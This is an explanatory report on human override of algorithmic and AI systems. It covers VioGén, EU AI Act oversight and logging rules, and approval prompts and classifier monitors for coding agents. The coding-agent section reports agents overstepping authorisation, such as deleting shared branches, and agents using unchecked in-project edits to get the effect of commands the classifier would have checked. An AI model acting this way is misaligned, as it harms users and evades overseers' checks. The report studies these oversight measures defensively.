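The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reports that the new version, VioGén 2, can no longer label a woman as facing no risk, and that police must enter more information about each victim. The new protocol took effect on 30 June 2025 and has four risk levels: low, medium, high and extreme.

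The reform hardly changed the power to override, and officers still can't lower a score. After the first assessment, they can raise the level if they see signs of danger that the form's indicators don't capture. At later assessments, they can also take account of information from other institutions. Sanz Gallardo describes the reform as expanding the scope for human oversight, and better information may help officers recognise a score that is too low.

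Removing the lowest level also makes override rates before and after the reform hard to compare. An officer who would once have raised a woman's risk level from "not appreciated" to "low" now finds it already set at "low", which alone could lower the override rate. The new label does not necessarily bring more protection, since the protocol still allows less frequent reassessment of low-risk women who have no court measures in force.

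### Poland and the UK

Other governments have made it harder to reject a system's output than to accept it. In 2014 Poland's job centres began using a computer tool to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. According to HIIG, a German research institute, 2% of people were in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third, and the rules made it hard to change someone's profile. *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, adds that the scheme shut many people out of employment programmes and gave them no right of appeal.

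Critics say clerks in the scheme almost never changed the result. HIIG's account supports the claim that changes were difficult, but it does not establish how rare they were. Even a reliable override rate near zero would not show that clerks agreed with the profiles or failed to examine them, because the rules discouraged changes.

The evidence for the claim about the UK is better. The Home Office, which runs the immigration system, uses a tool called IPIC to recommend cases for immigration decisions or enforcement. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment*, based on documents the campaign group obtained through freedom of information requests, reports that officials must explain rejecting a recommendation but not accepting one. They also have less time to change an acceptance than a rejection. The ICO, the UK's information regulator, quotes the Home Office as saying that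 staff consider each recommendation and have no targets for accepting or rejecting them.

Even without targets, having to write an explanation gives officials a reason not to override, as does a manager's penalty for departing from AI advice. The effect may be slight for one case and larger for an official with a long queue. Allegheny's staff overrode a third of mandatory labels even though they needed a supervisor's approval, so an extra step doesn't necessarily stop people from overriding. The British rule also makes auditing harder, because officials explain only the recommendations they reject and an auditor can't read why they accepted the others.

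## Approval prompts in AI coding agents

A programmer using a coding agent can refuse a proposal with one keystroke, but may have to decide whether to do so dozens or hundreds of times a day.

A programmer gives the agent a task in ordinary language, such as fixing a login page. A language model picks a step, such as reading a file, editing it or running a command, and the surrounding software carries it out on the programmer's computer. The model receives the result and picks the next step. A bad command can delete files or publish private code, so agents like Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex have usually stopped to ask for approval before riskier steps. In this section, an override means refusing the proposed step.

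Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples adapted from the company's incident log. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a project), and the agent tried to delete branches on a shared server. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent chose the job with the most similar name, which could have been a colleague's. Both actions looked like reasonable ways to do the task but went beyond what the user had clearly authorised. Asking the user helps because they know what they meant by the request, and the agent may not.

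### Why users refuse plans more often than commands

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's prompts about single actions but reject 39% of its plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic added plans so that users could review, edit and approve the agent's whole intended course of action before it starts.

Anthropic thinks the 97% approval rate for commands suggests that many users approve them by reflex. But most commands are harmless, and the whole gap between the rejection rates for commands and plans could come from a difference in how often the proposals are bad. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of bad proposals and rejects 2% of good ones, whether they are commands or plans. The reviewer will reject 3% of commands if 1.3% of them are bad, and 39% of plans if 47% of them are bad. Those base rates aren't absurd, because a command is often a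 routine test, while a plan can be "bad" merely because the user would have designed the feature differently.

Plans also give the user more to judge than single commands do. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) observes that most approval prompts show a raw command on a single line, the least informative format in common use. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code is in the script. A user can reject a plan to object to the agent's whole approach, but refusing one command leaves it unclear whether the user objects to the approach or only to that command. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) recommends that tools let users indicate which they mean.

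Users' self-reports provide better evidence of inattention. Salerno and colleagues asked 107 software practitioners about permissions. Only 48% said they read requests carefully, 21% said they approved by default, and 34% said they had become less careful over time. But 77% said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Many users therefore seem to review selectively rather than not at all.

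### Turning the prompts off

Many users have stopped seeing most prompts. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. It says 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules almost as broad, such as allowing anything run through the Python interpreter. It's unclear whether these two figures are shares of all active users or only of those with a rule, so either about 48% or about 24% of active users could have had such broad permissions. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

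The 97% approval rate therefore covers only the prompts left after users' rules had removed many routine commands. The remaining commands should have been more questionable on average, but users still approved nearly all of them.

Some people grant broad permissions just to stop the prompts. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" for this reason. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and found that inadequate user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had enabled automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some cases involved both). These reports can't show how risky automatic approval is, because they don't include sessions where nothing went wrong.

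Experienced users also override agents differently. According to Anthropic data reported by the technology news site The Decoder, new users automatically approved everything in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among users with roughly 750 sessions behind them. Over the same range, interruptions rose from about 5% to 9% of work steps. Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. An auditor who counted only refused prompts would miss those interruptions, although they may come too late to prevent damage.

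### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic tested human review by hiring 1,053 testers through a research company. Each worked on a coding task in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the researchers were measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

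Testers refused the dangerous command 13.6% of the time. Anthropic also gave the same commands to the classifier in its "auto mode", a language model that checks actions in place of the user, and it blocked 89%. The published counts imply the following breakdown:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Human review of this kind would have added little protection beyond the classifier. Testers refused only six (5%) of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so adding their refusals would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

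Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's catch rate stayed flat. The decline looks like the alert fatigue that researchers suspect in hospitals, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous commands appeared. If it didn't, the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been those who approved quickly from the start.

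The testers also had much less reason to be careful than a programmer working on a real project, because they had no code of their own to lose. A tester who wanted to finish quickly could sensibly approve almost anything. The 13.6% figure is good evidence that a prompt doesn't guarantee scrutiny, but it probably understates the share of dangerous commands programmers would catch in their own work.

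In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post on Anthropic's announcement, Simon Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that the classifier missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He would rather find a productive way to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm, which would make a missed error less harmful whether a person or a classifier reviews the actions.

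### How often each side blocks harmless actions

The experiment measured only catch rates, so a full comparison also needs the false-override rate. Anthropic did not report one for the testers, but other evaluations provide some of the missing figures:

| Reviewer and cases | Catch rate | False-override rate |
|---|---|---|
| Testers, planted dangerous commands | 13.6% | Not reported |
| Claude Code classifier, same commands | 89% | Not reported |
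| Claude Code classifier, Anthropic employees' actions | 83% | 0.4% |
| Claude Code classifier, ambiguous tasks | 30% | 32% |
| Lay users, simulated everyday tasks | 60% | 6% |

The third row comes from Anthropic's earlier account of how it built auto mode. The classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions. Anthropic treats all 10,000 as harmless. The classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user authorised. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

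Human users approve 97% of prompts, so if dangerous commands are rare, users can't be refusing much more than 3% of harmless ones. The classifier's rate is lower, at 0.4%, but the two figures cover different people and possibly different mixes of actions. Some of the users' refusals may also not be mistakes, since a person can reasonably refuse a harmless command that doesn't help with the task. On the available evidence, the classifier's higher catch rate on clear dangers doesn't come from blocking commands indiscriminately.

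The classifier did far worse when the limits of the user's request were unclear. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code on deliberately ambiguous tasks, in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope or the level of risk was not. Among the 160 actions that reached the classifier, it missed 70.3% of the unsafe ones and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones. It therefore blocked unsafe actions slightly less often than acceptable ones, which is no better than blocking at random. Anthropic has changed the classifier since that test in April 2026. Ji and colleagues report no human results on the same tasks, so people might have found them just as hard.

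The last row shows that people can do much better than 13.6% under other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. The 34 participants who had to approve every action refused 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages, and allowed 94.1% of those the task required.

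Yan's participants had an easier job than the coding testers. They saw 18 actions described in plain language, and seven were overreach, so a bad proposal was no surprise. Some of the overreach was mild. Most participants approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, and excluding that action raises the refusal rate to about 68%. The experiment is weak evidence of how well programmers judge shell commands, but it suggests that human reviewers can do better than the low catch rate in Anthropic's study.

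### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also looked at real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, using only accounts that had opted in to such use of their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm, from 0 to 10, and for how explicitly the user had requested the harmful action. A severity grade of 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database.

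Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained harm of grade 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested. Unlike the experiment, this comparison involves real work and real damage. But Anthropic did not assign users to the two modes at random. A programmer about to change a live database might switch to manual approval because the work is dangerous. Serious harm would then be more common in manual sessions even if people reviewed them well.

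Comparing only flagged sessions can also make one mode look safer when both are equally safe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 24 of 10,000 sessions in each mode involve serious harm. If the safety system flags 381 manual sessions and 1,000 auto-mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates of serious harm among flagged sessions will be 6.3% and 2.4%. This could happen if, for example, a blocked command made the system more likely to flag a session. Anthropic doesn't explain what triggered a flag or give the number of sessions in each group. The result is consistent with auto mode being safer, but it adds much less support than the size of the gap suggests.

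### Letting software check first

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August 2026. Later versions start in it on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). An action now goes through these checks:

1. Rules that the user has set to forbid an action or always ask about it apply first, as Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* explains.
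2. Actions that only read information go ahead, as do those covered by a user's narrow permission rules. Auto mode sets aside very broad permissions, such as those for any Python command.
3. Edits to files inside the project go ahead, because the user can review them later through version control, which keeps a history of changes.
4. The classifier checks everything else, including most shell commands. It sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive justification can't sway it.
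5. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to manual approval.

The third step leaves a gap. In Ji and colleagues' test, 36.8% of the actions that changed something were edits inside the project, which the classifier did not check. Agents sometimes used these edits to get the same effect as a command that the classifier would have checked.

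The classifier works in two passes. The first is quick and errs towards blocking, and the second reasons more carefully about whatever the first flagged. In Anthropic's tests, the second pass cut the false-override rate from 8.5% to 0.4% but raised the share of overeager actions missed from 6.6% to 17%. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the second pass is worthwhile only if a missed danger is less than about 780 times as bad as a needless block. That may be true for an ordinary project, where a needless block usually leads to one retry, but it may not be true for a company's live database. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to such systems themselves.

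OpenAI adopted a similar policy for Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates it with 10,000 actions inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent can work without asking permission. Under manual approval, users would have received prompts for the other 720. Instead, a separate AI reviewer examined them and refused seven. The agent found a safer alternative for four of these and stopped to ask the user about the other three.

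The Codex reviewer approved about 99% of the actions it saw, which is higher than the 97% approval rate that Anthropic considers a sign of careless clicking by people. OpenAI counts the high rate as evidence of usability, and can do so because it separately tested the reviewer on synthetic cases in which an agent overreached. The reviewer blocked 90.3% of them. Trębacz and colleagues caution that the system doesn't guarantee security and doesn't see what the agent does inside the sandbox.

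When software reviews an agent's actions, people have fewer decisions to make, but those decisions are not necessarily easier. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) may not have meant to let the agent overwrite the project's history. The user could immediately say whether they meant that, so it makes sense to ask people what they intended and leave routine checks to software.

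Fewer prompts don't guarantee better decisions. In another group of Yan's experiment, a model approved eight of the 18 actions and passed the other ten to participants, including all seven overreaching actions. Participants still approved 46% of the overreaching actions, compared with 40% among those who reviewed everything. A third group set standing rules in advance, but chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about.

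### The case for redesigning agents around people

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that poor human review largely results from how companies build and deploy agents. An agent produces more material than anyone can follow, and then a person who has mostly been watching must suddenly make an expert judgement. They also argue that people who rely on agents gradually lose the skills they need to judge them. If companies then treat approvals as a sign of good work when they train new models, approvals from tired reviewers could teach those models to write confident plans that are easy to skim. The paper presents this feedback loop as a risk, not an observed effect.

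Mitchell and colleagues want developers to give human judgement the same priority as the agent's abilities. An agent could finish a logical unit of work and show all its changes together, instead of interrupting the user for each command. Before an important step, it could ask users to record their own view or state the assumption their approval depends on. Employers could schedule breaks, have people regularly do the work without AI, and stop rewarding sheer output. They could also watch for reviewers who spend less time on each decision while approving just as much, although Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is workplace surveillance.

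Anthropic's experiment doesn't refute this argument, because it compared the classifier with people answering a long series of ordinary permission prompts, which is the design that Mitchell and colleagues criticise. Users' greater willingness to reject plans gives Mitchell and colleagues' proposal only weak support, because the base rates differ. Their paper doesn't test the proposals on coding agents, and cognitive forcing had mixed results in the experiments on meals and heart sounds.

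The two approaches also partly agree. Mitchell and colleagues accept automated checks for properties that don't require judgement, and nobody could give careful thought to 720 prompts in every 10,000 actions. They disagree with the new default mainly about what users should do once software has removed the routine prompts. If users stop reviewing, they may be poorly prepared for the few difficult questions that still reach them. An experiment could test this by giving programmers the same automated first check, randomly assigning some of them to review each completed batch of work, and measuring catch rates and false-override rates on their own projects.

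## What European law requires of human override and record-keeping

From December 2027, European Union law will require that someone can override an AI system used to choose job applicants or judge who should get a loan. A company can still decide for itself whether its coding agent asks before acting. The main law is the AI Act of 2024, which puts most of its duties on "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use, such as recruitment, credit scoring, education or migration control, or because it is a safety component of a regulated product such as a medical device. The Act doesn't cover software that only runs rules people wrote, so many of the drug alerts that doctors dismiss may fall outside it.

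### A power to override, without a standard for using it

The oversight rule is *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is "appropriate and proportionate", the people overseeing it must be able to:

1. understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
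2. remain aware of automation bias;
3. interpret its output correctly;
4. decide not to use it in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
5. stop it safely.

A rule that allows overrides in only one direction, such as the one that stops Spanish police from lowering a VioGén score, would be hard to reconcile with the fourth item unless a court accepted the limit as proportionate.

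The list gives people the power to override but doesn't say when they should use it. It sets no minimum catch rate or maximum false-override rate. A regulator could argue that oversight isn't effective if it misses most errors, but the article provides no test of effectiveness. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) complain more broadly that the Act places detailed obligations on providers but gives them limited practical guidance.

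The duty concerning automation bias is especially weak, because someone can know about the bias and still follow wrong advice. Physicians with 20 hours of AI training still did worse when ChatGPT's recommendations contained errors. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the duty is difficult to enforce and that the Act focuses too much on providers, when a system's design and the setting in which people use it also cause the bias. A provider can warn about the bias in the manual, but it doesn't control working conditions such as how much time a caseworker has for each file.

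The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, has some control over those working conditions. Under *Article 26*, it must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. It must also monitor the system. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a serious enough risk, it must suspend use and alert the provider and the authorities. If the system helps make decisions about people, the deployer must tell them it is being used.

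The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as using cameras to recognise faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. Police, border and asylum authorities are exempt where the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law.

### Logs that may leave out the override

*Article 12*, in the European Commission's text, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks or substantial changes to the system, to the provider's monitoring after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring in use.

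Human overrides are not on this list. A provider could reasonably include them, since a sudden rise in overrides may be an early sign of a malfunction. But the duty covers only what the AI system can record automatically. If a bank employee reads the system's score in one program and enters the decision in another, the system may be unable to record that the employee rejected its advice, and the bank could keep every log the Act requires without having a record of the override.

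Even the article's more detailed rules for biometric identification do not expressly require a record of whether the people who checked a match confirmed or rejected it. The logs must contain the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the identity of the people who checked the result.

Technical standards may eventually fill some of these gaps. According to VDE, a German engineering association, a draft standard on logging would have providers use their risk assessments to decide which events to record. A separate draft on human oversight was open for public comment until 7 October 2026, according to DIN (2026), Germany's standards institute. DIN's contents list for that draft shows separate clauses on disregarding, overriding and reversing an output.

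Providers must keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. Six months can be too short to learn whether an override was right. Employers may need a year or more to see whether a new employee stays, and some women were killed more than a year after their first VioGén assessment. An organisation that deletes its logs after six months could lose the system's recommendations before it knows which were wrong.

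Logs don't prove that anyone exercised oversight. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that some organisations rely on an organisation chart as evidence of oversight. It says they should be able to name the reviewer and show what would make that person intervene.

### When the duties begin

As of December 2026, none of these high-risk duties applies. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them days beforehand. The regulation left the articles on oversight, logs and deployers' duties unchanged.

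| System | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| High-risk because of its use, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk as part of a regulated product, such as a medical device | 2 August 2028 |
| Already in use by then, and intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |
| Already on the market by then, other users | Only after a significant design change |

Under the last row, some systems could stay exempt for a long time. A company that sells one unit of a recruitment tool before December 2027 can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. For regulated products, the Commission can also limit the oversight and logging duties where other EU law already gives equivalent protection.

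The European Parliament and Council justified the delay mainly by citing late standards and slow preparations by national authorities. Those standards are still mostly unfinished. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard, which covers how providers manage quality. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the amendment added time without fixing the Act, although her complaint is that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems.

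Since February 2025, providers and deployers have already had a related duty to address their staff's understanding of AI. The amendment softened this duty, so they must now take measures to support that understanding but need not guarantee that any employee reaches a particular level.

### When a score counts as a decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions cover decisions necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Where an organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

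An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve each decision. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor SCHUFA score. The applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA described its method only in general terms. It argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

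The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to grant a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank usually couldn't explain it.

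The same reasoning could apply to other systems whose advice people nearly always accept, but the overall acceptance rate is the wrong figure to look at. In the SCHUFA case, what mattered was how often lenders followed a low score. Here are two lenders with invented numbers, each handling 10,000 applications:

| | Lender A | Lender B |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations to refuse | 1,000 | 100 |
| Share of these followed | 99% | 50% |
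| Share of recommendations to lend followed | 70% | 100% |
| Overall acceptance rate | 73% | 99.5% |

Lender A rejects far more of the system's advice, yet an applicant with a bad score has almost no chance of getting a loan there. Staff at Lender B accept nearly all of the advice but overturn half of the recommended refusals. The SCHUFA reasoning applies much better to Lender A.

Even Lender A's 99% acceptance rate doesn't prove that its reviewers simply follow the score, because careful reviewers may also agree with an accurate system. The Court set no percentage, and it didn't explain how to treat a reviewer who thinks independently and reaches the same answer. Guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities, issued before the judgment, require the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision and to consider all the relevant data. A lender whose staff accept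 nearly every score would therefore have a stronger case if it could show that they considered facts missing from the score. A fixed limit on acceptance rates would be a bad substitute for that evidence, because the lender could meet it by overriding sound advice.

If a system's advice counts as an automated decision, the organisation must qualify for one of the exceptions and explain the logic involved. The judgment doesn't directly govern police tools such as VioGén, because a separate EU directive covers police data.

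### Professionals overseeing a biased AI

The law requires human oversight partly to prevent discrimination, and researchers at the European Commission tested whether it does. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023 for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

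The applicants were real people. Earlier that year, 528 members of the public had added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. They had also received a loan in a game and chosen how much of the proceeds to return. Each professional then saw 12 pairs of these applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The professionals earned more if the applicant they chose had solved more sums or returned more money.

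One group had no AI, and another had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. A third had a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men strongly and Germans less so. The researchers told the third group that relying on this AI might lead them to discriminate.

| Group | Gender | Nationality |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Favoured women | Favoured Germans |
| Fair AI | No clear preference | Favoured Germans |
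| Generic AI | Favoured men | Favoured Germans |

The generic AI reversed the professionals' preference for women despite the warning. The study had no comparison group without the warning, so the warning may have helped a little, but it didn't prevent the discrimination. The fair AI removed the gender gap but not the preference for Germans.

The professionals often went against the AI's advice. Even when it rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and they followed the fair AI no more often than the generic one. A high override rate therefore doesn't prove that people are filtering out a system's bias, because they can reject much of its advice for unrelated reasons and still be influenced by its bias.

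Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, and that they overrode the fair AI in favour of applicants who matched their own preferences. The claim about algorithm aversion seems too clear-cut, since the generic AI did change whom they chose. The professionals' preferences affected their choices about equally in all three groups. The simplest reading is that the AI's bias and the professionals' bias both influenced the result, and neither cancelled the other.

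The payments make the result harder to apply to real employers. Most participants would have earned more by always following either AI, so someone who overrode the generic AI to be fair could lose money. But employers can create similar pressure. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override. The amended AI Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on oversight and deployers' duties, which would be an obvious place for such advice.

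### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, argues that rules of this kind can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies from around the world. Some restrict decisions made solely by machines, but an agency can get around this by adding a nominal reviewer. Others stress that officials may depart from the algorithm, or require their involvement to be "meaningful". Green objects that people mostly can't do what these policies expect. They follow bad advice, override good advice, and don't reliably improve when given explanations or training.

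He then argues that ineffective oversight is worse than useless because it makes flawed systems seem acceptable. An agency can answer criticism of an inaccurate algorithm by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. If an error hurts someone, the agency and the vendor can blame the decision-maker, who may have had little chance of catching it.

Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one for that decision at all and to give evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public could then review the case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

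Article 27 of the AI Act requires public bodies and some companies to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before using it, and to describe how people will oversee it. But this description can be accurate even if the oversight doesn't work. Green's proposal would go further by requiring something like the heart-sound trial, with the agency's own staff and system.

His claim that people can't oversee algorithms is too sweeping if he means that nobody can. Some bail judges seem to have improved on their algorithm, and Allegheny County's call workers caught many of the wrong scores that a software fault produced. But his proposal doesn't depend on nobody being able to do it, because a test should show when an agency's staff are good at catching errors.

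The best reply to Green is that a test before deployment can cover only the problems someone has thought of. Nobody would have tested Allegheny's staff on that fault, because nobody knew it would occur. If call workers had been unable to disregard the score, the fault would have determined what happened to every affected family until someone found it.

The strength of this reply depends on how often overseers wrongly override the system. In an invented example, 1% of a system's 10,000 outputs are wrong for reasons nobody foresaw. Overseers catch 40% of these errors but also wrongly override 2% of the correct outputs. They fix 40 errors and reject 198 correct outputs, so the power to override is worth having only if missing an error is more than about five times as bad as rejecting a correct output. That may well be true when a child is in danger, but it is less likely when the decision is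 easy to reverse.

Green's proposal and the reply to it are compatible. An agency could let its staff override any output, in case something unexpected happens, but be barred from counting that power as a safeguard until it has evidence that staff use it well. Article 14 guarantees the power to override but doesn't require such evidence.

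## Which override policies improve decisions

The AI Act gives people the power to override high-risk systems, but organisations still have to decide who should override them and how easy it should be. Hospitals, public agencies, software companies and researchers have tried at least seven policies. A dash in the table means the studies behind that row did not measure the figure, so the policy may still have an effect.

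| Policy | Catch rate | False-override rate | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free override | 39% (car prices); 14% (planted dangerous commands) | 28% (car prices) | None added |
| Required reason | – | – | – |
| Second person's approval | 43% (wrong child-protection labels) | Below 34% (correct labels) | – |
| Hard stop | – (blocked some overrides that patients needed) | – (overrides of all kinds fell from 87% to 43%) | Up to three days without a needed drug |
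| Tiers by severity | – | – | Up to 30 seconds for a pharmacist's check |
| Independent first judgement | Rose from 36% to 52% (meals, three designs pooled); 52% against 65% without it (heart sounds) | May have risen (meals) | – |
| Automated first review | 83% to 90% (clear overreach by coding agents); 30% (ambiguous tasks) | 0.4% (ordinary work); 32% (ambiguous tasks) | – |

The tasks differ too much to rank the policies using the table. Allegheny County had no comparison group of staff who could override a mandatory label without a supervisor's approval, so it's unclear whether requiring approval raised or lowered either rate. Automated first review has the best figures, but they drop sharply when the user's wishes are ambiguous.

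Requiring people to give a reason, find a supervisor or phone a pharmacist makes overriding take more effort, which raises the threshold for it as a manager's penalty does. People should then reject fewer correct outputs but also catch fewer wrong ones. This improves decisions only if they had been overriding too readily. A required reason might also improve people's judgement by making them think. Hospital records show little sign of this, since many doctors chose "No Overridden Reason Selected" or typed random letters.

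Tiers let an organisation make overriding hardest where a needless override would do the most harm. But the treatment delays in the Philadelphia trial showed that severity alone is a poor basis for choosing the tier. A mandatory tier makes sense when the harm is serious and legitimate exceptions are extremely rare (a large $C$ and a tiny $p$ in the decision rule).

### The response that lets work continue

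Doctors dismiss roughly 80% to 90% of drug-interaction alerts, while Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts about single actions. Both groups usually choose the response that lets them get on with their work. A doctor has to dismiss the alert to finish the prescription, and a Claude Code user has to approve the action before the agent can continue.

Base rates could explain most of the difference between the two groups. In the Boston intensive-care study, roughly 75% of interaction alerts were needless, assuming that every alert the doctors accepted was sound. If 1% of a coding agent's commands are bad, a reviewer who correctly judges 98% of good outputs and 98% of bad ones would override about 74% of the alerts and 3% of the commands, even with no bias towards getting on with work.

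The mistakes are harder to explain this way, because they also lean towards letting work continue. Doctors dismissed an estimated 67% of the valid alerts, and Anthropic's testers approved 86% of the planted dangerous commands. Claude Code users, by contrast, can't be refusing much more than 3% of harmless commands. Base rates may still explain part of this pattern, since someone who knows that nearly all commands are harmless needs strong evidence to refuse one and will therefore let some doubtful ones through.

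The hard-stop trial is a better test because it randomly assigned clinicians to the two groups, so their patients should have been similar. Base rates therefore can't explain why clinicians who had to phone the pharmacy reordered the drug only half as often as those who were phoned by a pharmacist. The different forms of the warning may also have mattered, but the effort needed to continue with the order probably had a large effect of its own.

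### People with AI against the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence on whether people improve an AI system's decisions. It pools 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input.

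They measured differences with Hedges' $g$, which is roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation. People with AI did better than people alone ($g = 0.64$) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better ($g = -0.23$, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The second comparison sets a demanding standard, since an organisation may not know in advance whether people or AI will do better.

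The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both ($g = 0.46$). When the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone ($g = -0.54$). One research team tested the same design on different tasks with an AI that was right 73% of the time:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
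| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI. If so, free override is most useful where people are good at the task and least useful where an organisation adopted AI because it outperforms its staff. However, the averages weight all mistakes equally, so a combination that loses accuracy could still prevent more harm.

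*Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022–23, which raised the possibility that the losses were disappearing. A recent update, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), suggests they were not. It used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI, such as language models. The October 2026 version covers 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone ($g = 0.53$) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI ($g = -0.35$, interval −0.52 to −0.18).

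The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, because few researchers tested the AI alone. Removing eight outlying experiments reduced the loss to $-0.20$. Vaccaro and colleagues also checked only small samples of the agents' work. In one check, a second AI examined the data extracted from 30 papers and found no incorrect means, standard deviations or sample sizes.

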